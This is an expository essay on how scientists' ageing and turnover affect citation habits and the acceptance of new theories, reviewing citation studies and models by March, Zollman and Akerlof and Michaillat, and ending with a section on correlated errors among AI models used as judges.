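*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) examined 6,388 professors and researchers in Quebec who published at least once between 2000 and 2007. Professors aged 40 cited more recent papers than professors aged 28. From 41 until retirement, the papers they cited got older with each year of age.

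Citing older papers was not associated with writing fewer highly cited ones. Among professors who were still publishing, the number of papers in the top tenth by citations rose with age until 70. That comparison leaves out professors who had stopped publishing, so it overstates how productive the typical older professor is.

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed individual scientists over time, with a main sample of 1.1 million who had published for at least twenty years. The average paper they cited was 8 years old at the start of their careers and 12 years old after forty years, while the share of references at least ten years old rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Unlike Gingras and colleagues, Cui, Wu and Evans found no early period in which references became more recent. They counted scientists' age from first publication instead of from birth, which may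 explain part of the difference.

By comparison, a scientist who stopped reading after his first paper and kept citing the same works would, by the end of his career, be citing papers that were 48 years old on average. On this measure, scientists keep up with about nine tenths of the literature's movement. But they are more attached to their favourites. According to Pittwire, the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication.

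### Why an old reference is weak evidence of resistance

A reference shows that a scientist used or mentioned a paper, but it is weak evidence of what she thinks of newer ones. An oceanographer who accepted plate tectonics in 1967 might still have cited sea-floor surveys from the 1950s because they were the best available. The usefulness of old work also varies by subject. Cui and colleagues found that mathematicians' references were 12.7 years old on average and computer scientists' 7.1 years. A proof from 1990 is still valid, so this difference doesn't mean that mathematicians are more stubborn.

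Scientists may also return to old work because other people want them to. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the early hits.

Cui and colleagues looked for more direct signs of resistance by using a neural network to classify 236 million citations as critical or constructive. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over thirty years of a career, and critics tended to be older than the people they criticised. But the critical category includes any citation that contrasts or compares results. A chemist would count as a critic for writing that her method yielded 80 per cent and a younger colleague's 70 per cent, even if she had no theory to defend.

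Older scientists also seem to affect what younger ones cite. Pittwire reports that the same group later compared preprints with the published versions, looked at patterns within laboratories, and concluded that older researchers push younger colleagues towards older references, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers. The study of the 452 deaths could not observe this kind of informal influence. Still, a reviewer who asks for an older reference may be correcting an omission.

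More fundamentally, these databases don't record which ideas were right. A scientist's references look the same whether they ignored a correct result or a fashionable one that later failed. Citation ages therefore can't show whether older scientists resist new truths.

### Age, cohort and period

Even a clear link between age and citation habits can have three causes. Age effects come from growing older or more experienced. Cohort effects come from when someone trained, and period effects come from changes that reach everyone at once, such as online search. Researchers struggle to separate these effects because a scientist's career age is always the current year minus the year of the first publication.

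Suppose that the average age of a scientist's references, R, depends on career age A, calendar year Y and starting year C:

R = aA + pY + cC, where A = Y − C

Following one group over time reveals only a + p, because A and Y rise together while C stays fixed. If the group's references get 1.2 months older each year, the scientists' ageing could account for all of it (a = 1.2, p = 0), or half could come from a change that affected everyone (a = 0.6, p = 0.6). Comparing people of different ages in the same year reveals only a − c. Even with both comparisons, researchers have two equations and three unknowns, so they have to assume something about one of them.

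Gingras and colleagues acknowledge that their results may contain a cohort effect. Quebec's older professors were hired in the 1960s and 1970s, when there was less competition, so they may differ from younger colleagues for reasons other than age. Cui and colleagues found a similar rise in different historical periods and compared it with the average for all papers. This makes a period effect less likely to explain everything, but it does not completely separate ageing from cohort and period effects.

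Period effects are a real concern here. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) report in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the average age of references has been rising for decades in both the United States and Britain.

### Do scientists become less disruptive with age?

Larrègue and Gingras were responding to *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, which Cui, Wu, Evans and Yiling Lin published in *Science* in May 2026. The paper covers 12.5 million scientists and distinguishes two kinds of originality. A novel paper combines existing work in new ways, while a disruptive paper replaces existing work as the source that people cite. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. Early in their careers, about a quarter of researchers produced papers that ranked among the most disruptive 10%. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at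 least 40 years, the probability of producing such papers fell sharply with age in every field.

The measure is the disruption index from the study of the 452 deaths with an extra term, k:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the original paper but not its sources, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the sources. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper with only three later citations can score 0.33, if two of them don't cite its sources and k is zero. A score of 0.33 therefore doesn't show that a paper started a scientific revolution.

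They also used the *Science* paper's own data to rank countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their papers. The figure for China was only 26.9 per cent, although the average career age of its researchers was almost the same. The database, OpenAlex, could be responsible, because it leaves out references to works it does not hold. If a Nigerian paper mostly cites local journals that the database lacks, it can't record later papers as citing them, and the Nigerian paper will look disruptive. If young scientists' papers have fewer recorded references, some of the age pattern could arise in the same way.

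*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examines the age result with several alternative indices and calls for reconsidering what the disruption index measures. The index may well detect a real difference between the papers that young and old scientists write, but nobody has shown that this comes from a difference in willingness to overturn established ideas.

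The *Science* paper also claims that the end of compulsory retirement in American universities caused scientists there to cite older literature than British scientists did. The evidence for this is poor. The gap reached only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older in both countries well before the rule changed, with no visible break in the trend afterwards. In another database, Web of Science, the average age of references for 1995 to 2024 is 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for Britain.

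Some scientists may lose less of their originality than others. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, compared specialists with generalists, who keep moving into new fields. They modelled the number of fields F in which a scientist has worked after N papers as

F ~ N^β

For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, β was 0.72, so each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65 per cent. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, β was 0.23, which gives growth of about 17 per cent. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter with the highest β were more likely to write very disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, they were about as disruptive as specialists just starting out, although they published fewer papers.

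Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that a decline is not universal. But disruption fell with age in all four of their groups, so they disagree with the *Science* paper mainly about how low it falls and for whom. The two papers share two authors and use the same index, so neither is an independent check on the other. β describes a whole career, so entering a new field at 60 raises it. Moving between fields may keep people original, or people who still have original ideas late in life may be more likely to move.

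### Slow turnover in growing fields

If older scientists hold fields back, fields with more of them should take up new topics more slowly. Cui and colleagues found this pattern in ten fields between 1980 and 2020. The age of a field's scientists also predicted its later supply of new topics better than the supply predicted age. Cui and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause. A funding cut, for example, could produce the same pattern by stopping a field from hiring young people and then, a few years later, from starting new topics.

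A field's leading papers can also keep their position when few of its scientists are old. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes an "ossification mechanism" that Chu and Evans proposed in 2021. Once a field passes a certain size, progress slows, even if plenty is left to discover, because researchers have to work through so much accumulated knowledge to reach the frontier.

*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) examines the papers that together receive 80 per cent of a discipline's citations in a given year. These papers now make up a smaller share of the literature, and their average age has risen by almost five years. The list of the 50 most cited papers also changes less from year to year than it used to. Some of the rise in age may be an artefact, because the data come from OpenAlex, whose missing references make the literature cited in earlier periods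 look too young.

To find a cause, Houssard and colleagues simulated a literature in which scientists find some papers at random, heavily cited papers attract more citations, and the number of papers grows exponentially. As the simulated literature grew, established papers held their position for longer. None of these assumptions involves scientists' ages. The simulation shows only that growth could produce the pattern, but the explanation is plausible. More than 60 per cent of all papers have appeared since 2000, so newcomers must have written many of the citations that keep older papers among the most cited. A student facing thousands of papers will probably start with the ones everybody else cites. If so, replacing a field's members would not be enough to change which papers are cited most.

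Attention can also move away from a dominant scientist's work while he is still alive. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* begins with Piero Anversa, whose group claimed that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle. He and his collaborators sat on editorial boards and NIH panels, and he reviewed hundreds of papers for a leading journal. Almost none of the 452 stars had that much formal power. Other researchers could not replicate the experiments, journals retracted more than 30 papers, and Harvard forced Anversa out.

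The study then tracks citations to 28,504 subfields from the star-death data. It counts a collapse when a subfield's two-year change in citations is among the worst 0.5 per cent of all such changes. By this measure, 4,480 subfields collapsed. The main predictor is how far a subfield's ideas had spread beyond its own circle of coauthors. The odds of collapse were 74 per cent higher (interval 44 to 111 per cent) for subfields one standard deviation below the average spread than for those one standard deviation above it. Subfields in which stars had written a larger share of the papers also collapsed more often.

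This fits the idea that dominant scientists can protect weak work from criticism, but stars may also attract short-lived enthusiasm without blocking anyone. The subfields that collapsed had previously received unusually many citations. A fall in citations also doesn't prove that the work was wrong, and more than 80 per cent of the collapsed subfields received new grants afterwards.

### How machine learning researchers responded to deep learning

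In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than earlier programs. Until then, most machine learning researchers had regarded deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as impractical. Over the next decade, deep learning displaced the statistical methods that had dominated the field.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* follows 5,359 scientists who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences, and tracks their papers there until 2022. A language model called SPECTER2 turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. A scientist's persistence score for a year measures, from 0 to 100, how similar that year's papers are to all of the scientist's earlier ones.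 The average score was about 41.

The score measures how closely researchers stick to their own earlier work, whether or not that work used old methods. A researcher who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would score as highly as one who kept avoiding them. Scientists whose work was closer to deep learning before 2013 persisted slightly more afterwards, though the difference was only marginally significant.

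Before 2013, persistence made no difference to how often other researchers cited a scientist's papers. Afterwards, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among all papers at the same conference that year. This drop in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew to almost 3 points by 2022. Persistence and the other factors in the model, such as the number and standing of coauthors, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank.

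The estimate for impact depends partly on what one assumes about scientists who stopped publishing at these conferences:

| Version of the estimate | Change in citation rank per 10 points of persistence |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.8 |
| Compared only with papers on the same topic | −1.2 |
| Leavers keep their earlier impact | −1.9 |
| Leavers have no impact at all | +0.5 (not significant) |

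The last assumption is unrealistic, as the researchers say, but it shows how much could depend on people whose later work the study does not observe. The second row suggests that persistent scientists lost citations partly because their topics became less popular. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the loss to this, using a slightly different sample with a starting estimate of −1.5.

These estimates compare each scientist's work across years. They show that papers ranked lower in years when their author stayed closer to earlier work, but not whether persistent scientists did worse than flexible ones. To test that, the study matches 926 persistent scientists with 926 flexible ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent scientists published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

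The link between persistence and output also depends on how persistence is measured. On the main measure, an increase of one standard deviation, about 15 points, goes with roughly 0.4 more papers a year. On a measure that compares the topics of a scientist's papers, a one-standard-deviation increase goes with only 0.08 more. The loss of impact is similar on both measures, at 2.6 to 2.7 percentile points.

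*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* concludes that successful scientists adapted more slowly, though the effect was much stronger for productivity than for influence. Each additional paper in the previous year raised persistence by about 3 points, while going from the lowest possible citation rank to the highest raised it by only 1.5. Scientists who kept working with the same coauthors also moved less. Similarly, Cui and colleagues found that across science as a whole, people who worked with younger coauthors, changed institutions or took up new topics cited newer papers.

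### Converted or displaced?

The number of the 5,359 who published at the two conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, before rising to 841 in 2022. The sampling method would have produced a drop after 2012 even without AlexNet, so the fall is not by itself evidence of displacement. The 2012 count includes everyone who published that year, even students who wrote one paper and left research, while later counts include only people who came back, because nobody new can join the sample.

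The scientists who left were mostly those who had published little. An increase of one standard deviation in earlier output cut the odds of leaving by more than half. Persistence before 2013 did not predict who left. Some took their papers to ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013, but including those papers did not change the main conclusions. So there is little sign that deep learning drove out the people most attached to their earlier research.

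It is harder to tell how many of the established researchers who stayed converted to deep learning. Many probably did, because the topics at ICML and NeurIPS, where they still published, became steadily more like those at ICLR. The persistence score can't confirm this, because a low score shows that someone moved but not where they moved to. Classifying each scientist's papers by method would give the share who used deep learning before and after the change. Doing the same for newcomers would show how much of the shift came from established researchers converting and how much from newcomers replacing them.

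Growth can also change a field without anyone switching methods or leaving. If a field quadruples in ten years and every newcomer uses the new method, three quarters of its members will use it even if none of the original members do. Deaths and retirements probably contributed little to the switch to deep learning. By 2012, the scientists who left the two conferences had been publishing for an average of 13 years, and those who stayed for 15, so few in either group are likely to have died or reached retirement age by 2022.

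## Models of fields with and without turnover

Nobody can rerun the switch to deep learning with the departures taken out, but a modeller can take them out of an equation. The simplest such equation needs four numbers. Let a be the share of a field that accepts a correct theory, c the share of rejecters who convert each year, d the share of the field that leaves each year, and e the share of newcomers who accept the theory. If the field stays the same size, next year's share is

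a′ = (1 − d)(a + c(1 − a)) + d × e

Suppose 20 per cent of a field accepts the theory at the start. Each year, 1 per cent of rejecters convert, and newcomers, 90 per cent of whom accept the theory, replace 3 per cent of the field. In the first year, conversion raises acceptance from 20 to 20.8 per cent, and turnover then raises it to 22.9 per cent. Half the field accepts the theory after about 13 years, compared with about 47 years without turnover.

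The table shows how many years it takes for half the field to accept the theory at three conversion rates. In the third column, newcomers are only as likely to accept the theory as researchers already in the field.

| Rejecters who convert each year | 3% leave, 90% of newcomers accept | 3% leave, newcomers mirror the field | Nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 48 | 47 |
| 3% | 8.4 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
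| 10% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Without turnover, a field takes 34 years longer to change when conversion is slow and less than one year longer when it is fast. If nobody converts, a field without exits stays at 20 per cent permanently.

Turnover speeds acceptance of a new theory only if newcomers are more receptive to it than the people they replace. If newcomers accept the theory in the same proportion as the field, turnover slows acceptance slightly, because some of those who leave have only just converted. If older scientists train their students in the old theory, so that only 10 per cent of newcomers accept the new one, acceptance in the slow-conversion case never exceeds 32 per cent. The same field would reach 50 per cent in 47 years if nobody left or joined.

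The equation also treats conversion and exit as independent. If rejecters convert mainly because they argue with newcomers, or because a powerful opponent has died, stopping all exits would also lower c, and the harm would be greater than the table indicates.

### Newcomers who know less but differ

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organisation that benefits from newcomers even though they know less than the people they replace. Reality is represented by 30 yes-or-no questions, whose answers the computer sets at random. For each question, each of the organisation's 50 members either has an answer or has no opinion. The organisation has a "code", a set of official answers that starts out blank and works rather like a field's textbooks.

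In every period, a member who disagrees with the code on a question adopts the code's answer with probability p₁. The code in turn switches to the majority view of the members who have more right answers than it has, with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and five of them disagree while two agree, k is 3 and the code switches with a probability of 87.5 per cent. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, so members copy the code's wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

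With a fixed membership, everyone eventually agrees with the code, even where it is wrong, and nothing changes after that. The code ends up most accurate when it learns quickly and the members learn slowly, because members who conform quickly give up correct minority views before the code has learned them.

March then gave each member a probability p₃ of being replaced in each period by a newcomer with random opinions. This turnover always lowered how much the average member knew. But when members conformed quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods. Veterans knew more than recruits, but the code already contained most of what the veterans knew. When members conformed slowly, the organisation already had enough variety, and turnover made the code less accurate.

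March also ran the model without turnover in a changing world, where each right answer had a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. The code improved for a while, then declined until it was no better than guessing. With 10 per cent turnover, or about five of the 50 members per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. Without turnover, the code can't change once everybody agrees. If it has 24 of the 30 answers right at that point, it will have 19.5 right on average after 17 periods and will keep drifting towards 15.

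That result doesn't carry over directly to science, because scientists run experiments. Even an experienced chemist can come to disagree with the textbook after an unexpected result, so a field that nobody leaves would probably still do better than guessing. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to March's simulation, finds that letting members experiment has large benefits and that a little turnover also helps.

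Two other assumptions make learning easier in the model than in a real field. The code learns only from members who are better informed, but in a scientific dispute nobody can be sure who they are. The recruits' opinions are also random, whereas graduate schools select and train people who share most of the field's views. March warned that recruits who resemble the code would bring much less variety.

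### Newcomers who inherit their teachers' views

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, assume the opposite extreme, that students always adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. There are two paradigms, Better and Worse, and nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students at a rate λ, and each student is later evaluated for tenure by one randomly chosen tenured scientist.

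Adherents of the Better paradigm tend to do stronger research, but the evidence is noisy. An unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a Better candidate with probability α and to a Worse candidate with the higher probability 1 − β. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the "power" of the science, by analogy with a statistical test's chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. They add a bias ε towards one's own school. An evaluator from the Better school denies tenure to a Better candidate with probability (1 − ε)α and grants it to a Worse candidate with probability (1 − ε)β. For an evaluator from the Worse school, these probabilities are (1 + ε)α and (1 + ε)β.

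If σ is the share of tenured scientists in the Better school, it changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J, where J = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

J is a Better candidate's chance of tenure minus a Worse candidate's. The Better paradigm always wins if power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε). If power is lower, it wins only when its initial share is above a threshold:

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

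If a science wrongly rejects 40 per cent of Better candidates and rightly rejects 50 per cent of Worse ones, with a bias of 0.2, the Better school needs a starting share above 22 per cent to win. If it starts with 20 per cent, four out of five candidates face an evaluator from the Worse school. Better candidates then get tenure 55.2 per cent of the time and Worse candidates 56.0 per cent, so the Better school slowly dies out, whereas it would win from a starting share of 25 per cent.

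Better evidence can reverse the decline, but it has to be stronger the later it arrives. In this example, a power of just over 50.7 per cent would be enough while the Better school still has 20 per cent of the field. Once the school's share is close to zero, the power has to be 56.7 per cent.

Akerlof and Michaillat compare this to experiments in which entomologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar. The beetles ate eggs, preferring those of the other species, and the species that did better on its own sometimes died out.

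Retirement has no effect on which paradigm wins. Scientists of both schools retire at the same rate, so the rate cancels out of the equation, and σ follows the same path even if nobody retires. Akerlof and Michaillat do not discuss the case without retirement, but this result follows directly from their mathematics. It depends on the field being able to grow without limit. If the number of tenured posts were fixed, nobody could get tenure until somebody left, and a field without exits would stay at 20 per cent. Turnover would then determine how fast the field moved but not in which direction, so below the threshold, faster turnover would eliminate the correct theory sooner.

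The changes are also very slow. If each tenured scientist trains one candidate every ten years and there is no bias, the Better school in this example takes about 140 years to grow from 20 per cent to half of the field. The one-line model took only 13 years at its slowest conversion rate, because 90 per cent of its newcomers accepted the theory whatever their teachers thought.

The model can't show whether Planck was right, because it assumes that scientists never convert. Akerlof and Michaillat cite Kuhn for this assumption, although he thought that most scientists could be won over. If just one in 2,000 rejecters converted to the Better paradigm each year and nobody converted the other way, the Better school in the example would escape the trap from any starting share. If the bias were 0.8 instead of 0.2, about one in 150 would have to convert each year. So the trap is a serious danger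 only where bias is strong or almost nobody changes their mind.

### A fixed community that stops testing too soon

In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's models, nobody joins or leaves the field. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his set-up with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with to update her belief by Bayes' rule.

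Doctors learn nothing about the new drug from the old drug's results. If they all give up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and never correct their mistake.

Suppose six doctors are each 60 per cent confident in the new drug and all try it in the first round. If everyone sees everyone else's results, there is about a 7 per cent chance that unlucky results will lead all six to drop it at once. If they sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of two neighbours, the chance that any particular doctor drops it is about 2.5 per cent, and the others may keep using it. Zollman found the same pattern in his simulations, where communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

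In 2010 he used a version in which both options are uncertain and the simulation runs for 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members should disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly and then converge. His historical example was research on the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his stain did not show them well. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

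The advantage of having fewer connections depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the gap between the ring and the fully connected group was only about 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time. There was no gap from 53 per cent upwards, because misleading results become rare. A batch of 1,000 trials makes the better option look worse than a coin toss almost half of the time if its true success rate is 50.1 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of the time if the rate is 53 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues advise against using the models to recommend less communication, but they consider the benefit of transient diversity robust.

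No one leaves the community in any of these simulations, so they show that a community can find the better option without turnover, as long as its members don't all abandon it too early. We can only infer what turnover would add. A newcomer who had not seen the early results might start testing the abandoned drug again, which no veteran has a reason to do. But turnover could also remove the last doctor still prescribing the better drug.

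### Stubborn scientists who keep an option alive

Zollman found that making the researchers stubborn also preserves disagreement. In the 2010 version, a researcher's initial belief works like a set of imaginary past trials. Someone who starts with 2 imagined successes and 2 failures, and then sees 450 successes in 1,000 real trials, lowers her estimate from 50 to 45 per cent. Someone who starts with 2,000 of each lowers it only to 49 per cent and is much more likely to keep testing.

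When researchers were stubborn, meaning they started with very strong beliefs, the result about communication reversed. The fully connected group did best, because its members needed all the evidence they could get. Groups with few connections did badly, and many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

March's simulation also includes slow learners, who resemble useful holdouts. An organisation with a mix of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than one where everyone learned at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained the most knowledge from it. Nobody has a selfish reason to learn slowly, so such an organisation may well have too few slow learners.

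According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, individual inertia helps groups in the same way as noisy communication and sparse networks, by making them slower to settle on one solution. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that the same mechanisms can delay agreement on a theory that has already proved successful.

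These results support Kuhn's defence of the holdouts, but only when evidence can still persuade them. Zollman's researchers move a little with every result, so enough evidence will eventually change their minds. The like-minded neighbours in *Social Effects in Science* can hold out indefinitely. Turnover is useful against that kind of stubbornness, but it may be harmful in a field like Zollman's because it replaces people who still had a reason to test the unpopular option.

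A holdout also has to produce evidence that other researchers see. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success. The authorities eventually fined him, and he could not get his results published, so his work with patients did little to spread the bacterial theory among researchers.

### Fields that run out of questions

A field can also change because its old topics are exhausted. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010), in *Research cycles*, model researchers who divide their time between adding to existing fields and starting new ones. Nobody in the model holds a true or a false theory, so it concerns changes of topic and not of belief. The value of a paper to its author is

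v = ω − β ln(n/n₀) + θ ln(n₊/n)

Here ω is the field's potential, n the number of papers in it at the end of the period, n₀ the number it started with, and n₊ the number one period later. The second term reduces the value of a paper as the field fills up. The third is the reward from citations, which is larger when more papers follow. One unit of time produces one paper in an existing field or γ papers in a new one, with γ below 1 because starting a field is harder.

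New fields attract work in the next period, which leaves less time for starting others. Let I be the time that one unit of new fields attracts. If γI is below 1, researchers eventually start new fields at a constant rate. If it is above 1, bursts of new fields alternate with periods in which everyone works on existing ones.

The main simulation in a 2007 version of the paper by Bramoullé and Saint-Paul ignores citations (θ = 0) and sets β at 0.3, γ at 0.7 and n₀ at 2, with field potentials spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one unit of research time per period. These settings give I = 3.34 and γI = 2.3, which produces cycles. The number of new fields in each period is 0.7 × (1 − 3.34 × the previous period's number). Starting from 0.20, the number goes to 0.23, 0.16 and then 0.33. Fully exploiting that last batch would take 1.1 units of time, more than the researchers have, so they stop creating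 fields until the existing ones become less rewarding. These pauses last one or two periods, and the phases with new fields last one to six.

Exit can't be set to zero in this model without rewriting it, because every researcher writes papers in one period, enjoys the resulting reputation in the next and then disappears. But the cycles come from diminishing returns, not deaths, so researchers who lived forever would probably still leave a field once it had little left to offer. They would also collect citations for longer. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul show that a larger reward from citations makes cycles less likely and raises the steady rate at which new fields appear, and a longer life might have the same effects.

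This inference, like the model, assumes that scientists can change fields without penalty. Real scientists have skills and equipment tied to their old topic, and the established machine learning researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers. If a field's members were permanent and had such habits, they might wait much longer before starting anything new.

### Checks against data

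None of the four models has parameters estimated from a real scientific field. The results of March and of Bramoullé and Saint-Paul come from mathematics and simulation alone, and Zollman uses the ulcer story to illustrate his model, not to test it. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* applies March's model to staff turnover and innovation in companies with several units, but companies have managers who can decide whom to hire and how to train them, and a scientific field does not.

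Two of Akerlof and Michaillat's four historical cases come from medicine, and they show how long a practice can persist despite contrary evidence. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled early died 76 per cent more often than those bled later, yet a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1942. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than simpler surgery. Radical mastectomy still made up 86 per cent of breast cancer operations in 1968, and a large randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding only in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that senior doctors judged trainees by how well they carried out the existing procedure, so the evidence did not affect who got promoted.

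These cases were chosen because they fit the model, and they do not show how many doctors changed their minds and how many retired. Another of the four, the spread of Copernicus's theory, fits the assumption of no conversion rather badly. Belief in the theory spread rapidly after Galileo's telescope observations from 1609 onwards, which is hard to explain if views in astronomy changed only as astronomers trained students and retired.

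The one-line model is easier to compare with history. If none of the British scientists in the Darwin sample accepted evolution in 1859 and three quarters did ten years later, about 13 per cent of the remaining rejecters converted each year. At that rate, acceptance in the model rises from 20 to 50 per cent in 2.9 years with turnover and 3.4 years without it. But Darwin's theory was a famous success, and turnover matters most when hardly anyone converts.

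Publication records can supply d, but measuring c and e in an ongoing dispute would require a yearly survey of the field's members and newcomers.

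## Shared errors among copies of an AI system

In March's simulation, even badly informed newcomers could help the organisation, because each disagreed with it in a different way. A new copy of an AI system brings little of that variety. A laboratory that runs 1,000 copies gets 1,000 workers, but asking them all whether a result is correct may be no more informative than asking two or three independent judges.

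### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, and σ² is the variance of each judge's error, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error of the average estimate has variance σ²/n. If the errors of every two judges have correlation r, they cancel out less and the variance is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

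The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.3, m is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding judges soon stops helping, because m can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
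| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes that all judges are equally reliable and have equal weight, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real panels only roughly meet these conditions, but using the average correlation can still give a good approximation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that, for a panel of nine AI judges, this formula gives 2.18 and a method that allows the correlations to differ gives 2.16.

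The formula can also make a panel look better than it is. Correlation measures whether judges' errors rise and fall together from one question to the next, so it misses an error that all of them make on every question. If 1,000 copies rate every safety method 20 points too highly and otherwise make small, independent mistakes, r is close to zero and m is close to 1,000, but their average is still 20 points too high.

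Copies of one AI researcher are especially prone to this problem. They start with the same training and beliefs, and differ only in their instructions, what they have read since, and the randomness in how they generate text. If the original firmly holds a false belief about a question, asking more copies won't reveal the error, even if their answers to other questions vary widely.

Shared errors cause problems when copies of an AI system choose which experiments to run, interpret the results or check each other's work. They do not limit how much work the copies can do, since a thousand copies can still run a thousand different experiments.

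### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often large language models choose the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

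Two people working separately would also choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random, because some wrong options look more plausible than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake. A more worrying result is that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even when different companies had built them. After accounting for accuracy and other characteristics, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points of agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.

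Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone. The simplest version of the measure is

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

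If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model assigns to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

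They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 per cent right against the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent. Across nine judges and 39 models, similarity predicted higher marks even after accounting for accuracy. Akerlof and Michaillat assumed that scientists favour their own school in the same way, but career interests cannot explain the bias in AI judges.

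Using several different models as referees might not help an unorthodox paper much. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was a mistake, but an applicant underrated by one model could not rely on another model to rate them more accurately.

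### Panels of AI judges in 2026

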